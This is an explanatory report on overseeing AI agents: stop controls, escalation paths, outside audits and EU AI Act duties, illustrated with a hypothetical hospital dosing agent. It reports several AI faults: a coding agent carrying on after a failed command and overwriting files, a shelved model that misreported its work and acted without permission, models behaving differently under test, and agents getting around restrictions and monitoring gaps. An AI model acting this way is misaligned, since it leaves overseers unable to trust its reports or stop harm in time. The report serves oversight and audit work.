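Rotating the people who oversee agents is still mostly a proposal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and sharing long jobs among several people. By Turan's formula, four pharmacists who each reviewed 50 proposals would catch 87% of the harmful ones, while one pharmacist reviewing all 200 would catch 38%. Anthropic's results suggest a smaller gain, because the testers would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands even if a change of reviewer had fully restored their early performance.

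Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors among the cases to see whether the reviewer catches them. The study of 1,053 testers did this, so the technique works as a measurement. That study doesn't show whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful, because nobody in it received feedback and tried again. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing their results, but practice may explain part of the improvement.

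The hospital could plant 50 wrong doses over several months, using invented patients so that no approved dose could reach a real one. If the pharmacists caught 40, their true catch rate for such errors would probably lie between 67 and 89%. The set should include both subtle and obvious errors, because detection can vary greatly from one error to another. The hospital should tell staff that it runs these tests and how it will use the results, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could turn into performance ratings. If the pharmacists caught only 10, the cost formula would favour taking these decisions away from the agent until the hospital found a better way to review them.

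## Stopping, undoing and passing a problem upward

Even a careful pharmacist will approve some wrong doses, and the triggers will let others through unseen. The damage then depends on how quickly the hospital can stop the agent. As a rough estimate,

harm ≈ harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop).

Suppose a faulty update makes one in five of the agent's 200 daily proposals harmful, and the proposals take effect at once. At £50,000 per harmful dose, the hospital loses about £1,390 a minute on average. If staff need 30 minutes to notice, an hour to find a manager who will agree to a shutdown and five minutes to carry it out, the expected harm is about £132,000. If the pharmacist on duty can decide alone in two minutes, the expected harm falls to about £51,000.

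### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began making trades that nobody had intended. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight lost over $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

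A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of order switched it on. Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the full order was filled. But in 2005 engineers had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the program, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

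Knight could have found the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, so they probably spent much of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. A hasty repair can therefore increase the harm per minute.

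An automatic cut-off would have acted much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up buying about $3.5 billion of shares and selling another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. These positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. Even at a tenth of that pace, they would have reached the limit and tripped a working cut-off within ten seconds. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

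### What each control does and where it fails

| Control | Example in the hospital | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | A button cancels waiting changes and removes the agent's access to patients' records | The patient has already taken the dose |
| Rate or spending limit | The agent can change at most 10 doses an hour | One dose is enough to kill |
| Automatic cut-off | Software halts the agent after pharmacists reject three proposals in an hour | Nobody measures the kind of harm that occurs |
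| Staged release | A new version runs on one ward for two weeks | The fault affects only patients on other wards |
| Delayed execution | Each change waits 30 minutes before it takes effect | The patient needs the change at once |
| Rollback | Staff restore the earlier dose or the earlier software version | The harm is physical, or the earlier version is also faulty |
| Safe fallback mode | The agent drafts proposals, and pharmacists set every dose | Too few pharmacists are on duty |

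Rate limits reduce the harm per minute, while automatic cut-offs shorten the time to notice and decide. A delay lets staff cancel changes before they take effect. If T is the total time to notice, decide and stop, and D is the delay, harm lasts for T − D minutes, or not at all if D is longer than T. In the earlier example, the pharmacist who could act alone needed 37 minutes. A 30-minute delay would leave seven minutes of harm and cut the expected loss from £51,000 to about £9,700. But patients who are already on a dangerous dose would wait longer for a correction, so the hospital should send urgent changes straight to a pharmacist.

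Staged release is useful only if the new version handles real cases at each stage. Knight installed its code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the trading scheme that used it didn't open until 1 August, so the early stages could reveal little. Each stage also has to last long enough for rare errors to appear. If pharmacists check every proposal for two weeks on a ward with 20 proposals a day, the earlier sampling formula gives them a 94% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of proposals, but only a 7% chance of seeing one that affects one in 4,000.

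Rollback requires a saved copy of whatever it is meant to restore. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it. Gupta couldn't recover the overwritten files. They were only experiments, but the same sequence could destroy medical records. A stop button would probably have helped little, because an agent can overwrite files faster than a person can spot the mistake. Copying the files first would have made the error reversible, and checking that the folder existed would have prevented it.

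Stopping an agent halfway through a task can be dangerous. If the agent has cancelled a patient's heart drug but hasn't yet ordered the replacement, a stop leaves the patient with neither. The hospital's software should treat the two steps as one change, so that either both take effect or neither does. Staff also need to know what state the system is in after a stop. Al-Refai and colleagues suggest status displays that distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe operation.

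A stop control also works only on the organisation's own systems. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation loses this direct control once its agents deal with agents that others run. If a hospital's agent has already sent an order to an outside pharmacy's agent, the hospital can't recall the order by switching off its own agent. It would need a way to cancel the order, agreed with the pharmacy, and should test it in advance.

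### The Tempe crash, second by second

A moving car is a harder case, because braking too late and braking hard for no reason can both cause a crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) combined the car's log with video of the operator and reported the main events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

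| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classes her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
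| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classes her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The system detected the woman in good time but didn't identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

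Uber had programmed the system to wait one second if avoiding a crash would need very hard braking. During that second, the car didn't brake hard or alert the operator. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could still prevent the crash after the wait, the car would use it. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

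Uber's reason was that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. This concern was legitimate, because a car that brakes suddenly for nothing may be hit from behind. But Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, but they suggest that Uber had disabled a safeguard that could have saved her life.

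### Whether a person can be the last safeguard

With automatic braking suppressed, the operator was the only remaining protection. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

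This operator plainly broke the rules, so the crash doesn't show how well a conscientious operator would have done. The NTSB therefore also drew on earlier research, which consistently finds that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, especially when failures are rare. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

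Uber's design made the job even harder because the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, so the operator could have succeeded only by noticing the danger without a warning. A person can serve as the last safeguard only if the warning leaves them enough time to understand it and act. A pharmacist who receives an alert at the start of a 30-minute delay may have enough time.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert operators who look away from the road for several seconds. It also phased out the one-second wait and let the system brake hard to make an impact less severe.

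### Why blame falls on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation. Designers, managers and operators share control of such a system, but the public mainly sees the operator.

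Elish applied this to Tempe. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the operator. The NTSB published its first findings about the software two months later. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator had some control, since watching the road would probably have been enough to avoid the crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Blaming the operator was partly justified, but it left out the people who chose to suppress the braking and remove the second operator.

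Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, the radiation machine, gave patients overdoses, the manufacturer took the blame. The machine had shown its operators that it had given no dose, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects operators to take more of the blame when an accident is publicized immediately, before anyone has examined the design. To guard against this, the hospital can record who chose each safeguard, who accepted its known weaknesses and how much time it gave the pharmacist to act.

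### An escalation path for the hospital

An escalation path needs named roles, deadlines, deputies and a default for when nobody answers. It should also give the people closest to the problem authority to stop the system without asking permission. The hospital's path could work as follows:

1. **Stop.** Any nurse, doctor or pharmacist who suspects a fault can stop the agent on their ward. The software cancels waiting changes, switches the agent to drafting only and alerts the duty pharmacist.
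2. **First response.** The duty pharmacist has 10 minutes to reply. After that, the alert goes to a named deputy, who has another 10 minutes.
3. **Default.** If neither replies, the software stops the agent on every ward and calls the medication safety lead.
4. **Patients first.** Within an hour, the safety lead or their deputy lists every patient whose dose the agent has changed since the fault could have begun. Doctors check those on the most dangerous drugs first.
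5. **Evidence.** An engineer saves the logs and the running version before anybody attempts a repair. The safety lead makes any report the law requires.
6. **Restart.** Only the medical director or a named deputy can restart the agent, after reading a written account of the cause and the results of new tests.

Stopping the agent should be much easier than restarting it, because stopping it unnecessarily costs far less than leaving it running with a serious fault. In the earlier example, handling each case without the agent costs £200 in staff time, while a fault that makes one in five proposals harmful costs an average of £10,000 per case. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 2%. A nurse with a reasonable suspicion doesn't need to prove it before stopping the agent, and the hospital shouldn't punish staff for false alarms raised in good faith.

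The default for a single unanswered proposal is harder to choose, because leaving the dose at 100 mg would have been right on Tuesday evening but could have caused an overdose on Monday. If a proposal would reduce a possibly toxic dose and no pharmacist answers, the software should therefore call the ward doctor before the next dose is due.

The hospital should also rehearse the escalation path, including at night, and time each step. A drill might show that the deputy's phone number is out of date or that the stop button doesn't cancel pending changes.

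### A test result that stopped a release

The safest time to stop a system is before anyone uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

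Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Both faults would make an agent harder to stop in time. People notice problems later when an agent's reports are false, and unauthorised actions can increase the harm done before then.

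Knight also sent 97 emails before the harm began, but the people who received them didn't treat them as warnings. At OpenAI, the test results led the company to stop, even though the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. This is good evidence that an escalation path can work under commercial pressure. But it is a single case, known mainly from what OpenAI chose to disclose, and a company that ignored similar results would have little reason to announce it.

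## Audits by outsiders

A company's account of its own test results is hard to trust until someone independent has seen the evidence. An outside audit can provide that check. A person or organisation that neither built nor runs the system compares what the system did with a stated standard and reports the result. The audit depends on the record, which has to meet the conditions described earlier.

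### What an auditor does

Suppose the hospital hires an auditor a year after introducing its agent. The work would have five stages:

1. **Criteria.** The auditor and the hospital agree in writing on what counts as a pass. For example, a pharmacist must approve every dose change above 20% before it takes effect, and someone must answer a stop alert within 20 minutes.
2. **Sampling.** The auditor, not the hospital, picks the cases to examine.
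3. **Tests of controls.** On a copy of the system, the auditor submits a 50% cut without approval to see whether the software refuses it. The auditor also triggers a stop alert at 3 a.m. and times the reply.
4. **Report.** Each finding comes with its evidence, its severity and the hospital's response.
5. **Follow-up.** Some months later, the auditor repeats the tests that failed.

The auditor also draws 300 dose changes from the pharmacy's dispensing records and looks for each one in the agent's log, because a sample from the log can't include unlogged changes. If six have no entry, the log is missing about 2% of changes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3%.

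The criteria are harder to set for some risks than for others. A hospital can define a late approval exactly, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can yet do the same for the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system. Developers seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" such risks is premature. An auditor can still publish the evidence and reasoning, but a "pass" would suggest a standard that doesn't exist.

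### Internal audits before outside ones

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an influential five-stage process for a company's own staff to audit AI, and illustrates it with an imaginary company's smile-detecting photo booth. In scoping, the auditors compare the product's purpose with the company's principles and consider whom it could harm. In mapping, they identify the people involved and interview them. They then collect documents, such as records of the training data, and test the product by trying to make it fail. In the last stage, reflection, the company weighs the risks and decides whether to fix the product, launch it or abandon it.

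Internal auditors can work before launch and see material that outsiders rarely get, but they answer to the organisation they are judging. The photo booth's auditors could recommend against a launch, and their employer would decide whether to follow the recommendation and whether to tell anyone about it.

### Auditing an organisation, a model or a use

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes audits of the organisation that develops a model, of the model and of the applications built on it. A clean result from one type of audit is weak evidence about the others.

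| What the auditor examines | Typical question | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation | Do its people follow sound procedures? | Does the supplier test each update before release? |
| A model | What can it do, and how often does it fail? | Does the model calculate doses correctly from a given blood test? |
| A particular use | Does the whole system work safely in this place? | Does the agent get the latest blood test? |

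If Monday's blood test came from the midnight copy of the laboratory's data, an audit of the model would have missed the fault, because the model responded correctly to the data it received. An audit of the supplier would probably have missed it too, because the hospital's own engineer chose the copy.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of an organisation-level audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. This risk depends on a company's monitoring and permissions as well as its models.

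### What each level of access allows

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the organisation lets them see. A model's weights, in the table below, are its parameters.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Send test cases and compare the answers | The system fails on these inputs at about this rate | Why it fails, and what it does outside tests |
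| A copy of the agent's software | Change one instruction, memory or tool at a time | Which component causes a behaviour | Whether the live system is set up the same way |
| Internal records and staff | Read logs, incident files and unpublished test results | Whether people followed their own rules | Events that nobody recorded |
| Model weights | Examine internal activity, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | What the model might do in other conditions | How the organisation uses it |

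These levels of access have no simple ranking, because weights and records reveal different things. An auditor with the weights but no records could study the hospital's model for months without learning about the midnight copy, while even a complete set of records, without the weights, might not show whether the model had an ability it never displayed.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from queries alone. Auditors of search engines and other online services have long used pairs of fake accounts that differ in one detail. This is harder with AI agents, because commercial products rarely let outsiders see or control everything that shapes an answer. Hagar therefore ran the election-news experiment described earlier on open-source agent software. In one comparison, a stored memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by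 6.3 percentage points. The comparison shows that the memory caused the increase, but a commercial product built on the same model may handle memories differently.

Outsiders have mostly tested advanced models by querying them, often when the model is finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Harm can occur while a company is still using a model internally, well before release. Many risks depend on the controls around the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research tests models for deception and wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two reasons don't depend on who gives them.

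*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research institute GovAI, proposes embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's. It recommends starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear escalation path for urgent findings.

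Three 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how access and terms can vary even between one evaluator and one company. In May, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review the company's case about AI that automates research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey offered as evidence had too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

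The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but cannot check the facts behind it. For the third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that second judgement.

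### Does the record understate the risk?

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a way to organise such assessments. The evaluator first surveys the developer's record of misbehaviour by its models, then judges whether that record understates the risk. The second step is needed because a short list of incidents can mean either that the models behaved well or that nobody was checking for misbehaviour.

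One way to approach the second step is to search for incidents again by a different method. Suppose a developer's monitors have flagged 40 cases in which an agent got around a restriction. An auditor searches the same logs independently and finds 20 cases, 10 of them already on the developer's list. The monitors therefore caught half of the cases the auditor found. If they caught the same share of all cases, the total is

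N = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80.

Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two searches miss cases independently. If both tend to overlook subtle cases, the true total is higher than 80. The method also can't count anything that happened where no log existed, so the auditor has to list the activities that the monitors don't cover. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that an outside test in 2026 found gaps in the company's monitoring. OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

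### Whether audits change conduct

Some of the best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a study of more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages and told them in advance that they would certainly be audited. After construction, independent engineers dug samples from the roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. The gap between this estimate and the village's accounts measured the missing spending.

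In a study by Olken, audits of village projects cut missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28%. Olken assigned the audits at random, so they almost certainly caused the drop. But most of the losses continued, and project officials in the audited villages hired more of their own relatives, which auditors were less likely to penalise. Similarly, if a hospital's auditors check only the times of approvals, staff might approve things on time without taking more care.

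Studies of vehicle fleets suggest that a recorder can also change behaviour. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared fleets with and without recorders and estimated that the devices cut accidents by about 20%. The fleets weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them may explain part of the reduction. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017) found that risky driving by commercial drivers fell more when a warning light in the cab was combined with coaching from supervisors, based on the videos, than when drivers had only the light. The light alone did no detectably better than a recorder that gave no feedback.

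These effects came from people changing their behaviour. Indonesian officials knew that an auditor was coming and stood to lose money or reputation, and drivers could expect a conversation with a supervisor. Reading a model's log doesn't change its parameters, so its behaviour in a ward will improve only if a person retrains it, changes its instructions or restricts what it can do. A model that can recognise an audit may also behave better only during the audit. The 8 points and the 20% are therefore evidence about how the staff who build and supervise AI systems might respond to audits, not about how the systems would.

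The most relevant AI research concerns face analysis. In 2018, the outside audit *Gender Shades* found that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions, and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

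The auditors needed only queries to get these results. The study wasn't randomised, and the companies may have tuned their products to the published test, but the contrast with the two unnamed companies suggests that public criticism had an effect. Anyone could repeat the test and name the products that failed. A hospital's private audit puts less pressure on the supplier unless the hospital can refuse to renew the contract.

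### New York City's hiring law

A legal duty to commission an audit may achieve little if nobody can tell whom it covers. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

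The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool.

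The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it weak. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% didn't reach the right department. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city could fix some of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, to say why.

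### Independence, payment and liability

Auditors who depend on the organisation they audit have a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

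For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A regulator could still copy the whole arrangement by assigning auditors to hospitals and having a second team recheck a tenth of the cases.

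AI developers mostly still choose their own auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team, says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. This removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hesitate to offend a company whose cooperation it needs.

An auditor's right to publish matters as much as money. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material was important to the findings. The November terms are better because readers can tell when the company has withheld something important.

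Government auditors don't need a company's money, but they may face political pressure over their results. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked officials at the US centre that tests AI models to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but it is unclear who could sue. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on its accounts when buying shares. But in *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. Someone who certifies an AI dosing agent as safe looks more like the aircraft inspector, though a court might disagree.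 Heavy liability could also backfire if it leads auditors to accept only narrow questions and fill their reports with disclaimers.

### The commitment by six US companies

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the end of December, each company is also due to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review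 its compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract, even one that gives the auditor little access.

Some companies have already done more than sign. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The January board reviews could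 be an early test of that influence, although an auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month to find anything for the board to consider.

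## What laws and standards require

The pledges by the six US companies are voluntary. The European Union has put similar safeguards into binding law through its AI Act of 2024, but in July 2026 it postponed most of them. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems, listed in Annex III, that are used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rest are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

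The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the hospital were in the EU, its supplier would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer. The dosing agent would probably count as a medical device.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
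| 14 | Build it so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Provider | The same dates |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider | The same dates |
| 26 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign trained overseers with authority | Deployer | The same dates |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026 (stand-alone only) |

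### What the Act says about logs and oversight

Article 12, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires logs to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act lists minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

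Mahale points out that the Act sets no minimum content for the logs of any other stand-alone system. The European Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to fill in the details, but its 32-word specification for logging amounts to an instruction to cover everything in Article 12, and so refers them back to the Act.

A provider must also keep general descriptions of a system for longer than records of what it did: ten years for the technical documentation, but only six months for the logs. If an auditor were hired after a year, the hospital could already have lawfully deleted the first six months of logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

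Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar control. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness may not be enough to make them good reviewers. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

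### Why the EU postponed these duties

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the system requirements for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products, the new start date is 2 August 2028. The main reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting without them could have raised costs considerably.

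The Commission originally proposed making the start of the obligations depend on whether standards were available. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Providers therefore have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

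Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares providers the cost of rebuilding old products, but it gives them a reason to avoid improvements that would count as a significant change. The exemption may matter less for AI agents, because their suppliers often replace the underlying model, though providers and regulators could disagree about whether a new model is a significant design change.

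The Commission may also narrow the duties for products before they take effect. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's logging and oversight duties in those cases. Machinery has already moved to its own regulation, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to reflect the same requirements.

### Reporting a serious incident

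A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider three time limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

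- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

These deadlines are the latest a provider may report. The provider must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects that the system did. It can send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't have to work out which step was responsible before telling the authorities.

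After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before making any change to the system that could affect later findings about the cause. In the hospital, if an engineer switched the agent from the midnight copy to live laboratory data during the investigation, this might destroy the evidence that the copy was at fault. The engineer should save the configuration and logs first, as in the escalation path described earlier.

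Medical devices are a partial exception, because the AI Act requires their providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as an AI agent discriminating against one group of patients when it sets doses. They report deaths and injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has the same deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident has drawn criticism. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to design a reporting process. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions whether people will apply the threshold for "serious" consistently. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), offered only a draft on 26 September.

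### Whether the postponement affects Article 73

The 2026 regulation did not change the start date of Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's online guide to the Act, *Article 73*, still gives as 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, reaches the same conclusion for all duties that the amendments don't specifically address. The main change is that if one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the provider usually reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. This change doesn't cover AI in regulated products.

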